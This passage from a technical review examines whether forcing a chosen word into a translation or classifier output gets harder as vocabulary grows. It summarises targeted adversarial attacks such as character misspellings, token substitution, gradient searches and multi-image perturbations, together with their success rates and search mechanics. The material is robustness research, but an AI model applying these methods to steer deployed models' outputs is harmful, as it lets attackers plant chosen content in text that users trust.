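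Later work gives little reason to revise this. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the code from Grivas and colleagues on two more language models and found no unreachable words. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes a way to identify unreachable tokens from a model's outputs, without access to W. An attacker could use it to rule out impossible targets in advance.

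A small number of dimensions does restrict a model in other ways. According to *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), an output layer with too few dimensions can't reproduce the true next-word probabilities in every context. Grivas and colleagues show that two dimensions also allow only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four words. The top choice is less restricted, since all 1,000 words on the circle can rank first even in two dimensions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) concludes that the limit on dimensions doesn't affect greedy decoding in theory, though a particular trained model may still have unreachable words.

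### A limit that applies to every classifier

The calculations so far concern one layer. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives a limit on robustness that holds for any classifier, but only under strong assumptions about the data. Each image must come from a generator whose input is a latent vector, a list of random numbers that each follow a standard bell curve. The generator must also be smooth, so that a small change in the latent vector makes only a small change in the image.

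Suppose that K classes are equally common, and let s be the distance between two latent vectors. The theorem then gives a minimum for the share of images that have an image of another class within distance s:

$$\text{share} \ge 1 - K\left[1 - \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right) + s\right)\right]$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof relies on a known result about bell-curve distributions: among all regions that contain a given share of the probability, those with a flat boundary have the fewest points close by. No classifier can keep images farther from other classes than flat boundaries would. Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler formula for five or more classes, in which the share of images without such a neighbor shrinks roughly like $e^{-s\sqrt{2 \ln K}}$. (The printed version of that formula has the distance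 between images in this exponent, but the proof requires the latent distance.)

As K grows, the guaranteed share rises, so it becomes easier to cause an error of some kind. The theorem covers only untargeted attacks, but the result about bell curves also applies to the region of a single target. The table shows the largest possible median distance in latent space under each calculation, leaving out images already in the target class. For comparison, a latent vector with 100 entries typically has a length of about 10.

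| Equally common classes | Any other class | One chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 3.09 |
| 50,000 | 0.16 | 4.11 |

The limit for a chosen class rises slowly with the number of classes, increasing by a third from 1,000 classes to 50,000. The number of classes affects the second calculation only through the target's share of the images. A class with 1% of the images has a limit of about 2.3 whether there are 100 classes or 50,000, and a class with one image in a million has a limit of about 4.8. Words in a real vocabulary differ enormously in frequency, so if the same reasoning applied to text, the target word's frequency would matter more than the size of the vocabulary.

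These figures are maximum distances, so they don't show that real attacks follow the same pattern. Fawzi and colleagues compared the untargeted limit with attacks on actual classifiers for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They calculated that at least a quarter of the images should have an image of another class within 36% of the typical length of an image vector, but their attacks needed only about 3%. In latent space the two were closer, with a limit of 1.6% and a measured distance of 0.6%. SVHN and their other dataset, CIFAR-10, both have ten classes, so the experiments don't test how robustness changes with K.

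### The extra cost of a chosen class

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied how much farther a targeted attack has to move an image than an untargeted one. They define the targeted risk from class i to class j as the probability that an image from class i lies within distance ε of a point that the classifier assigns to j. Averaging over the source classes gives the risk for one target, and averaging over all pairs gives the overall targeted risk.

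Their theorem concerns images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. It assumes that each class's region fills at least some fixed fraction V₀ of the space of possible images, however large n becomes, and that the images of a class aren't packed too densely into a small part of that space. The proof has two steps. Starting from the target's region, one adds every point within a distance ε₀, chosen so that the enlarged region fills at least half the space. In high dimensions, most points lie fairly close to any region of that size, so a further expansion by ε covers nearly everything. A distance of ε + ε₀ is therefore enough for almost all images, where

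$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi}\ln\frac{1}{V_0}}$$

If the regions all have equal volume, ε₀ is 0.86 for ten classes, 1.48 for 1,000 and 1.86 for 50,000. As in the bell-curve calculation, ε₀ grows very slowly with the number of classes.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure changes by mean squared error, the average squared change per pixel value. For a fixed mean squared error, the total distance ε grows with the square root of n, while ε₀ stays the same. The extra distance is therefore negligible for large images, and they conclude that choosing the target requires almost no extra change, relative to the total, in high dimensions. However, the theorem compares two distances that are sufficient for an attack. The shortest successful attacks with and without a chosen target could be much smaller than either, so the ratio of their sizes needn't approach 1.

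To test the prediction, they resized the same photographs to four resolutions and trained separate classifiers for each. One dataset has 15 kinds of vegetable seed, another has 30 kinds of food, and the third consists of AI-generated images that the classifier has to match to one of ten image generators. For each dataset and resolution, they attacked the most robust of 16 classifiers and recorded the mean squared error at which 90% of attacks succeeded. Targeted attacks needed between 2.2 and 3.9 times as much as untargeted ones on average. Since distance is proportional to the square root of mean squared error, the corresponding ratios of distances are smaller:

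| Dataset | Target | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, 15 classes | average | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Seeds, 15 classes | hardest | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food, 30 classes | average | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food, 30 classes | hardest | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Generators, 10 classes | average | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| Generators, 10 classes | hardest | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

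An attacker targeting a particular class needed a perturbation about one and a half to two times as large as one who accepted any wrong class, and at most about two and a half times as large for the hardest class. In practice, the attacker could reach every target class from every source class.

The evidence that the ratio shrinks as resolution increases is less consistent. The ratio falls steadily for the average food target, and in that dataset the same type of classifier was the most robust at all four resolutions. For the image generators, it falls at first and then returns to about where it began, but that row includes three different types of classifier, so the classifier changes as well as the resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the irregularities mainly to numerical noise, because the changes at high resolution are extremely small.

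It's also doubtful that the theorem explains the results. On the food images, the extra distance for an average target rose from about 1.7 at the lowest resolution to 3.2 at the highest, whereas ε₀ is constant in the proof. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are packed into tiny parts of the space, which get relatively smaller as resolution increases. When they put realistic values into the corresponding formula for untargeted attacks, the lower bound on the probability of success fell below zero, so it guaranteed nothing. They leave open whether the pattern comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of neural networks.

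For vocabularies, the experiments are mostly useful for measuring the gap between causing any error and causing a chosen one when there are 10 to 30 classes. The number of classes never varied within a dataset. The assumption about V₀ is also harder to defend for text. With 50,000 tokens, the average region can fill at most 1/50,000 of the space, and a rare token might have a far smaller region or none.

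### From hidden states to sentences

In the output-layer calculations, an attacker can move h freely, but a real attacker changes the input, which affects h through many layers of the network. Changing one word could move h a long way, or there might be no input that produces the necessary h. Grivas and colleagues suggest that some tokens may be very hard to produce even though they have a region, because the rest of the network rarely or never produces a state inside it. We can't tell directly from the vocabulary size which states the network can produce.

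The theorems about images also depend on arbitrarily small changes, which aren't possible in text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about a million variants that differ in a single token. Sadrizadeh and colleagues move the vectors of the input tokens slightly in a direction that should raise the target's score, then replace each result with the most similar vector of a real token. The replacement can bring the search back to a sentence it has already tried, so the algorithm accepts it only when the sentence is new and otherwise continues from the vectors it had before the replacement. An attack can fail at the replacement step even if the target's region is close to h.

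The half-space formulas describe the choice of a single word with all earlier words held fixed. An altered input can change the earlier words of the output, and the decoder then computes a different h at the position where the attacker wanted the target. Meyer and colleagues point out that the first new word depends only on the last vector in the final layer, but predicting several words requires the vectors for the whole prompt. They divide the space of prompts into regions by the full text that each prompt produces. These regions shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, so the maximum length of arbitrary text that a prompt can produce grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. A keyword attack can aim for any of many scattered regions, so neither distance formula applies to its target as a whole.

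## Classifier experiments with few and many classes

Researchers can change the number of classes in an image classifier while keeping most other things fixed, which is hard to do with a translation model. Image experiments can therefore isolate the effect of the number of classes. But attacking an image classifier is simpler, because pixels can change by tiny amounts and the model makes only one decision per input, so these experiments don't measure how hard it is to control several output words in a row by replacing input words.

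### Adding classes to the same dataset

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained nine classifiers on MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The smallest classifier only had to tell 0 from 1, the next one also had to recognize 2, and so on up to all ten digits. They attacked each classifier with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that should make the correct class y less likely:

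$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x, y)\right)$$

This attack is untargeted. To aim for a class t, an attacker would subtract the gradient of the loss for t instead. Li and colleagues chose a weak attack because a strong one might have hidden the differences between the classifiers. They varied ε and found that classifiers with more digit classes were less robust.

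More classes usually also mean more training images, so Li and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways. In the first, they used all the training images for each digit, so the total grew with the number of digits. In the second, they trained every classifier on 10,000 images divided equally among its digits, or 5,000 per digit with two digits and 1,000 with ten. Robustness fell as digits were added in both versions, so neither the total number of images nor the number per digit can easily explain the result.

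Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, ran a similar experiment on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They used four attacks, including FGSM, an iterative version called PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They measured the share of correctly classified images that the classifier still got right after the attack, so these attacks were also untargeted. Robustness fell on all three datasets as the number of classes grew, with some random variation. However, the amount of training data grew too, and Sun and colleagues found in a separate experiment that adding data can itself reduce robustness at first, then increase it once there is enough. The version with 10,000 images per classifier is therefore better evidence.

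Another problem is that both studies added classes in the order of their labels. Separating 0 from 1 is easy, but a classifier for all ten digits must also separate 4 from 9 and 3 from 5. The loss of robustness could come partly from these similar pairs. Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that similarity matters considerably. They built three datasets with 11 classes each and 1,000 training images per class. The classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures in the first dataset, ordinary ImageNet categories in the second, and bands of brightness in the third. The classifier for styles was the least robust and the one for brightness was the most robust.

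Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) dealt with most of these problems in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 images but merged some of the labels. The simplest classifier learned only "dog" and "other", for example, while the most detailed learned all ten classes. They then tested every classifier on the same task, telling dogs from everything else. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes, so the result doesn't depend on one favorable ordering. They also trained all the classifiers on adversarial examples, a standard defense.

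Classifiers with more labels were again less robust. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference, but classifiers with four or two labels were clearly harder to attack. However, the ordinary accuracy of classifiers trained without the defense rose slightly with more labels.

This is the most relevant of the three experiments for targeted attacks. An attack counted as successful if it made the classifier label a dog as anything else, or label something else as a dog. The second kind is a targeted attack. If the test images were evenly divided among the ten classes, as in the standard CIFAR-10 test set, nine out of ten attempts were targeted. The overall decline would then be hard to explain unless forcing the chosen class also became easier with more labels, which is the opposite of what the 2018 claim would predict. This is only an inference, because Qian and colleagues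 don't report the two directions separately.

The result is consistent with the geometry of the output layer. If everything else stays fixed, an extra word can only make a chosen word harder to reach, but here the whole network was retrained for each set of labels. The two-label classifier's training could focus entirely on the one boundary that the test measured, while the ten-label classifier also had to learn to resist attacks that turned cats into trucks. Qian and colleagues kept all ten classes and recovered some robustness by training ten separate yes-or-no classifiers and choosing the class with the highest score. For a small network under a PGD attack, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 55.5%, but for a larger one it rose only from 61.7% to 63.6%.

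*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) offers another explanation for why classifiers with many classes might be fragile: when there are many classes, an image's internal vector tends to be nearly at right angles to almost all of their vectors, so a small disturbance can change the prediction a lot. This would make it easier to cause some error, but it doesn't imply that an attacker can choose which one.

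### Aiming for a chosen class

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, took 30,000 MNIST images and tried to make a classifier label each one as each of the nine other digits, which made 270,000 attempts in all. Their attack finds the two pixels that would most raise the target digit's score while lowering the others, sets both to full brightness, and repeats until the classifier outputs the target or the attack has changed 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded 97.1% of the time, and the successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels.

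The remaining 2.9%, about 7,800 attempts, were concentrated in certain pairs of digits. The digits 1 and 7 were very hard targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy ones. The hardest starting digits to disguise were 0, 2 and 8. The digit 1 may be a hard target because the attack can only brighten pixels, and an image of a 1 has few bright pixels. Papernot and colleagues also tried an attack that only darkens pixels, which succeeded in just 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

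These failures are probably due more to the attack than to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner's attacks can raise or lower pixel values, with no limit on the total change. They reached every target tried on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows the average size of the change, measured as the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

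| Dataset | Classes | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Random ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 |

With 1,000 classes, a random target requires a perturbation three times as large as the easiest target does, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 times for ten classes. The larger ImageNet pictures probably don't explain this, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks narrows as images get larger. So the relative difficulty of reaching a chosen target may well grow with the number of classes. But part of this growth comes from the easiest target getting easier, because Carlini and Wagner estimated it on ImageNet from 100 randomly chosen classes, and the best of 100 options will usually need a smaller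 perturbation than the best of nine.

The absolute distances are much harder to compare, as Carlini and Wagner warn. An ImageNet picture has 268,203 pixel values in their setup, while an MNIST digit has 784. If we spread the change for a random target over all the values in an image, it comes to about 0.063 per value for MNIST, 0.006 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for ImageNet. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is the easiest to attack by this measure. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes but differ by a factor of about ten, so something other than the number of classes must have a large effect.

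Black-box attacks give similarly mixed results across datasets. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that the SimBA attack needs more noise on datasets with fewer classes. Two other attacks needed much smaller changes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which has more classes but also larger images.

The number of classes can also appear to matter only because the attack is weak. Carlini and Wagner ran the targeted version of FGSM at many perturbation sizes and counted a failure only if none of them produced the target. For random targets, it succeeded on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, but on only 2% of images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A version that takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time succeeded on 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 99% of ImageNet images. FGSM moves an image in a single fixed direction, which will rarely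 lead to the target class when there are 1,000 classes.

Some target classes are much harder than others, even when the number of classes is fixed. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack that uses CLIP, a publicly available image model, as a stand-in for classifiers the attacker can't inspect. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attack's success rate averaged 93.6% when the target was "bicycle" and 40.5% when it was "road". For "road", the rate ranged from 14.6% to 93.1% depending on the classifier. The paper suggests that classifiers recognize some classes by features such as color, which are hard to imitate in an adversarial example.

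A direct test of the 2018 claim would run a strong targeted attack on classifiers that differ only in their number of classes. This should be feasible, since *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) trained classifiers on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100. It used them to test a method for detecting attacks, not to measure how often attacks succeed.

### One change, many chosen labels

Forcing a classifier to output one label out of 1,000 is still much less demanding than forcing a model to output a chosen sentence. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, made the attacker's task harder by requiring one perturbation to work on many images at once. Given n images, each with its own target class, the attacker looks for a single perturbation P that, when added to each image, makes the classifier assign that image its target class. For example, the same P might make the classifier label a cat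 as a tree and a house as a dinosaur.

Fort adds P to all the images, calculates how improbable each target is under the classifier, and adjusts P to reduce the average improbability. He repeated this for 200 steps on a standard ImageNet classifier, with targets drawn at random from its 1,000 classes. In batches of up to about 160 images, the classifier labeled every image as its target. Larger batches produced more successes in total but also some failures, probably because the search concentrated on the easier images.

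There are 1,000¹⁶⁰, or 10⁴⁸⁰, ways to assign labels to 160 images, and Fort's attack could produce the one he had picked. Specifying that assignment takes about 1,600 bits, ten times as many as specifying an exact ten-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000. A huge number of possible outputs therefore doesn't by itself make a targeted attack infeasible, at least when the attacker can adjust some 150,000 pixel values. However, the largest pixel changes were well above the limit researchers commonly use, although they got smaller at higher resolutions. The 160 labels were also separate decisions, whereas each word in a sentence affects the next.

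Fort uses these results to estimate how many regions of different classes surround an image. Suppose that N regions are within reach, and that each belongs to one of C classes at random. A given region then has the right class for one image with probability 1/C, and a given perturbation is right for all n images with probability 1/Cⁿ. For at least one of the N options to work, N/Cⁿ must be at least 1, so the largest feasible batch is

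$$n_{\max} \approx \frac{\log N}{\log C}$$

With a batch of 100 images and 1,000 classes, N is about 10³⁰⁰. Fort gives only a rough order of magnitude, 10 to the power of some hundreds, because the model ignores differences in the size and position of the regions. The batch of 160 is what his search achieved in 200 steps and may not be the maximum.

The formula predicts that the number of classes has a weak effect. If N stayed at 10⁴⁸⁰, an attacker could control 480 images with ten classes, 160 with 1,000 and about 102 with 50,000. Going from 1,000 classes to a full vocabulary would reduce the number of images the attacker could control by about a third. We don't know whether N would stay the same, since Fort didn't vary the number of classes while holding the rest of the setup fixed. He later applied the same approach to language models.

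### Label sets as large as a vocabulary

Some text classifiers, such as those that tag documents with product categories or Wikipedia topics, have almost as many labels as a language model has tokens. Each document can have several labels. In *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, Qaraei and Babbar (2021) attacked two such models, APLC-XLNet and AttentionXML, on datasets with 13,330 and 30,938 labels. These experiments are closer to attacks on translation models than the image studies are, because the attacker has to replace words.

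Qaraei and Babbar tried to push a correct label out of the model's top few predictions (the top five in their examples) or to force a chosen wrong label into them. Their attack hides one word at a time to see which words matter most for the label, then replaces those words with alternatives suggested by BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They also ran the forcing attack on only those documents with at least one correct label similar to the chosen wrong one.

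| Model | Labels | Remove a correct label | Force a wrong label | Force, related documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet | 13,330 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| APLC-XLNet | 30,938 | 90% | 2% | 16% |
| AttentionXML | 13,330 | 84% | 2% | 12% |
| AttentionXML | 30,938 | 97% | 37% | 38% |

Forcing a label was much harder than removing one in every case, as the 2018 argument would lead us to expect. But the number of labels doesn't explain the differences between the forcing attacks. Forcing worked far better with the smaller label set for APLC-XLNet, but with the larger one for AttentionXML. It also succeeded more often when the document was already related to the target, probably because the model already gave the target a higher score.

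According to Qaraei and Babbar, forcing a label is difficult because suitable words are hard to find. An attacker who wants to remove a label only has to find and replace the words that support it, but adding one requires finding new words among a very large number of possibilities. BERT's suggestions are also meant to fit the existing text, so they may rarely include words that point to an unrelated topic. A better search might therefore succeed more often, as it did for images.

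Labels that were rare in the training data were easier to remove than common ones, by more than 30 percentage points for both models on both datasets. In one case, replacing "executives" with "companies" in a text about stenography pushed the rare label "shorthand" from the top five to seventh place. Training methods that give more weight to rare labels made them 10 to 40 points harder to remove. Qaraei and Babbar didn't report how frequency affects the forcing attack, which is the relevant one for an attacker who wants a particular word. The effect might well be reversed there, since a label whose low score makes it easy to push out of the top five should also be hard to push in.

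## Translation experiments that vary how likely the target word is

The two main experiments on forcing a chosen word into a translation kept each translation model's vocabulary fixed. They varied the target word's rank, which is its place in the model's ordering of candidates before the attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the success rate fell more than tenfold between rank 2 and rank 100. Sadrizadeh and colleagues found that it rose over the same range in one of the two language pairs they tested. Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have tested which difference matters most.

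### Misspelling the source to replace one word

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked models that translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Because these models read characters, an attacker can misspell source words by replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping characters. The attack is not allowed to turn a word into another known word, because changing "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, would put "nude" into the translation without the model making a mistake.

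Even a short sentence allows thousands of edits, so the attack estimates their effects instead of trying each one. Let J be the loss, which for a targeted attack is minus the logarithm of the target word's probability. The model represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Replacing character a with character b at position j of word i moves the 1 from one place in the list to another, and the loss changes by approximately

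$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

If the derivatives are −0.8 for b and 0.3 for a, replacing a with b should lower the loss by 1.1, which would roughly triple the target's probability. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the derivatives, enough to score 12,000 replacements for a sentence of 20 ten-letter words and an alphabet of 60 characters. The method treats the other edits as combinations of replacements.

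When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed one character in every word of the German test sentences, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual increases in loss was 0.61. The estimates are accurate enough to pick out promising edits, but a search that relied on them alone would make many mistakes. Their targeted attack therefore uses a beam search over misspelled versions of the source. At each step it keeps the five most promising versions, scoring each by its measured loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit. The search can change at most 20% of the characters, so a 100-character sentence allows up to 20 edits and takes on the order of 100 forward passes.

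Even random edits could make these translators produce errors. Inserting one character into every word reduced the German model's BLEU score from about 32 to 4.3 when the insertions were random and to 3.9 when gradients guided them. Guidance mattered much more when the attacker wanted to remove a particular word, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call muting it. Successful guided attacks changed an average of 1.9 characters for French and German and 1.5 for Czech, while random attacks needed between 5.3 and 7.7.

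In a "push" attack, the target has to replace a particular word of the translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues started with the easiest version, in which the target is the model's second choice for that word. They plotted success against α, the minimum BLEU ratio required to show that the rest of the sentence was preserved. The push attack succeeded much less often than the mute attack, and gradient-guided edits again did far better than random ones. They don't give the numerical values for the curves.

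The paper has only one sentence on the result for rank 100, which reports a success rate more than ten times lower than at rank 2 but doesn't specify the language or α. Since the rate at rank 2 can't exceed 100%, the rate at rank 100 must have been below 10%, and was probably well below that.

Two examples show how many more edits the less likely word needed. To get the second-ranked "ruin" in place of "feminist", the attack changed "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin", which takes two edits. To get the 100th-ranked "throwaway" in place of "competition", it changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which takes at least 13 edits out of a budget of about 16 for a sentence of that length. Many other words at rank 100 may have needed more edits than the budget allowed.

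### Getting a word in anywhere

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked publicly available Marian translators from English into French and German, using 1,000 sentences per language pair from WMT14, a standard collection of test sentences. Their attack replaces whole tokens of the source instead of characters, and it succeeds if the target word appears anywhere in the translation. It minimizes the sum of two terms:

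$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_k(t) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \cos(v_i, v'_i)\right)$$

Here $p_k(t)$ is the probability of the target word t at position k of the translation. The other term measures how far the n source tokens have moved from the originals. It compares vectors $v_i$ and $v'_i$ from a language model, which should reflect meaning better than the translator's own vectors. (The paper calls the weight α, but λ avoids confusion with the BLEU threshold.)

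The weight λ determines how readily the attack changes the source. Suppose the attack replaces one token in a 27-token sentence with a fairly unrelated one, at a cosine distance of 0.8. With λ = 10, the replacement lowers the total only if it raises the target's probability by more than about a third, while with λ = 1 an increase of 3% is enough. The attack starts with λ = 10 and, if it fails, tries 4 and then 1.

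Each iteration starts by setting k to the easiest position for the target:

$$k = \arg\min_i \left(\max_j z_{i,j} - z_{i,t}\right)$$

The attack then adjusts the source tokens' vectors and replaces each adjusted vector with a real token's vector. To choose the token, it converts the translator's vectors into language-model vectors with a linear function and picks the token whose converted vector is closest in direction to the converted adjusted vector. Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained this function together with GPT-2, the language model that supplies the vectors. Because k can change at every iteration, an attack that first aims for the start of the translation might place the word near the end.

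The experiments also take the target word from the easiest position. For rank 100, this is the position where the 100th-ranked token is closest to the top-ranked one. The table gives their success rates alongside those of Seq2Sick, the attack by Cheng and colleagues. Source similarity has a maximum of 1 and covers only the newer attack's successes.

| Target | French: success | French: similarity | French: Seq2Sick | German: success | German: similarity | German: Seq2Sick |
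|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 | 76.13% | 0.91 | 69.26% | 78.60% | 0.90 | 68.66% |
| Rank 10 | 80.84% | 0.87 | 63.93% | 75.25% | 0.86 | 61.71% |
| Rank 100 | 85.50% | 0.84 | 61.87% | 80.83% | 0.83 | 62.58% |
| "War" | 99.29% | 0.83 | 86.68% | 83.84% | 0.77 | 27.41% |

Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that their attack succeeds more often as the target's rank increases. That is true for French, where the nine-point rise is too large to be chance. For German, success dips at rank 10 and ends about two points higher than it started, which is within sampling error for 1,000 sentences. Seq2Sick became less successful in both languages, mostly between ranks 2 and 10.

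As the target words became less likely, source similarity also fell steadily, and the average loss of BLEU rose from 17% to 23% for French and from 20% to 27% for German. The paper reports that weakening the similarity constraint produces more successes and less similar sentences. So some of the success at rank 100 probably comes from larger changes to the source, and the success rate might well fall with rank if every attack had to preserve the same similarity.

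Perhaps the most surprising result is in the last row, where "guerre" (French for "war") was easier to force into the translation than the model's own second choice, even though it has no special connection to most of the test sentences. Seq2Sick shows the same pattern in French but not in German, where it succeeded on only 27% of sentences. The paper prints the German keyword as "krieg", although German nouns are capitalized. If the attack targeted the lowercase form, which is a much less common token, that might explain some of the difference.

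### Why the results point in opposite directions

Sadrizadeh and colleagues took the idea of ranked targets from the 2018 paper but don't discuss why their trend differs. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates attacks that replace particular output tokens with chosen ones from attacks that introduce chosen tokens anywhere in the output. The two translation studies also used different kinds of translators, trained on different data, and one translated into English while the other translated out of it. The explanations that follow are inferences from the studies' designs, because no experiment has changed these features one at a time.

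Seq2Sick ran on the same translators and targets as the newer attack, and its French success rate at rank 100 was still 89% of its rate at rank 2. In the 2018 study, the corresponding figure was below 10%. Most of the disagreement with the 2018 study therefore probably comes from something Seq2Sick and the newer attack share, such as the free choice of position, the looser rule for success or the use of whole tokens.

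The free choice of position could account for a good deal of it. Suppose a translation has three positions and the attack can close a gap of up to 7 logit points:

| | Position A | Position B | Position C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for the word at rank 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Gap for the word at rank 100 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

If the experimenter picks the position at random, the attack succeeds two times out of three at rank 2 and one time out of three at rank 100. If the attack can choose the position, it succeeds at both ranks by using position A. A real translation has 20 or 30 positions, and at some of them the model's 100th choice is not much less likely than its first. Sadrizadeh and colleagues saw success drop when they fixed the position, which fits this explanation. The explanation also predicts a larger drop at rank 100 than at rank 2, but they discuss the drop alongside other tests at rank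 2 and don't report whether it is larger at rank 100.

The rule for success also differs, because the later attack, unlike the push attack, could succeed while leaving the original word in place and damaging the rest of the sentence. A stricter rule would probably exclude more successes at rank 100, where the loss of BLEU was greater, but it's unlikely to produce a tenfold difference by itself. Even a perfect replacement of one word in the middle of a 27-word translation lowers BLEU by about 10%, so an average loss of 23% doesn't suggest that most of the translations were badly garbled.

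Character edits seem much better suited to likely targets than to unlikely ones. A misspelling the model doesn't recognize removes information about the source word, so the model has to rely more on the surrounding text. The word it originally ranked second for that position may then become its top prediction without further edits. A word ranked 100th would still be behind many others that also fit the context, and the attacker would have to find a nonsense string that happens to raise its probability above theirs.

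Whole-token replacements don't have this problem, because the attacker can sometimes write the target's equivalent into the source. Putting "war" into an English sentence is an obvious way to get "guerre" in the French one. Such an example is invalid, but it still meets the success rule. The 2018 attack couldn't insert the equivalent word, because it did not allow edits that produced known words.

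Success might also have risen with rank because the model's second choice at a position is often a near-synonym of its first. In an example from Sadrizadeh and colleagues, the model first translated "rescue package" as "plan de sauvetage", and the target was its second choice, "programme". Their attack changed "bureaucracy" to the fragment "workforc" much later in the sentence, and the model switched to "programme de sauvetage". That is also a reasonable translation, so this success is close to harmless. Seq2Sick instead produced an invalid example by changing "package" to "Programs" to get "programmes".

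When two French words translate the same English word, an attacker may have no natural way to make the model output one instead of the other. An unrelated word usually has its own English equivalent. Replacing a source token with that equivalent would raise the success rate and lower the similarity, as happened for French. This can't be the whole explanation, because Seq2Sick could make the same replacements and its success fell with rank. A simple test would be to count the invalid examples at each rank.

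The retries probably matter too. Failed attacks get two more tries with a weaker similarity constraint, which should help most where the first try fails most often. This could flatten a decline in success rate, but it can't by itself make rank 100 easier than rank 2, because failed attacks at rank 2 get the same extra tries. Searching longer also seems to help only up to a point. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) describes an attack that inserts one word to make a translator skip a whole sentence. Its success rate rose noticeably with the number of iterations up to about 100 and then leveled off.

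### From rank to vocabulary size

Neither experiment shows what happens when the vocabulary grows. If success depended only on the target word's rank, an attacker who could force any of the top 50 words could force 5% of a 1,000-word vocabulary but only 0.1% of a 50,000-word one. The 2018 claim about "most possible target words" would then be true, even though no particular word had become harder to force.

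The experiments also cover only a small part of the range of ranks. Rank 100 is within the top 0.2% of a vocabulary of 50,000, so results at that rank provide little evidence about typical words. Wu and colleagues provide some by running Seq2Sick on an English-to-Chinese translator with about 59,000 output tokens, using target words sampled from the vocabulary. If they sampled uniformly, which they don't specify, the average target would have a rank of nearly 30,000.

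Seq2Sick got the target word into the translation for 59% of sentences, but 44% of those successes were judged invalid, which leaves about a third of all sentences. The attack is far from guaranteed to work, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that typical words can't be forced into a translation. The result depends on allowing the word to appear anywhere in the translation.

Success in the same test depended heavily on the attack. A simpler word-substitution method succeeded on less than 1% of sentences, and randomly replacing 30% of the tokens never produced the target. These two methods did remove a chosen word from 85% and 54% of translations, respectively, but Wu and colleagues judged more than 60% of those successes invalid. Someone who tried only these methods might have concluded that a vocabulary of 59,000 tokens makes targeted attacks nearly impossible. Weak attacks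 gave the same false impression with image classifiers.

### Translators retrained with other vocabularies

A translation model's output vocabulary is fairly easy to change. Most translation models use subwords, and a common way to build a subword vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring units into a new unit. The word "cat" starts as three tokens and becomes one after enough merges. The number of merges largely determines the size of the vocabulary.

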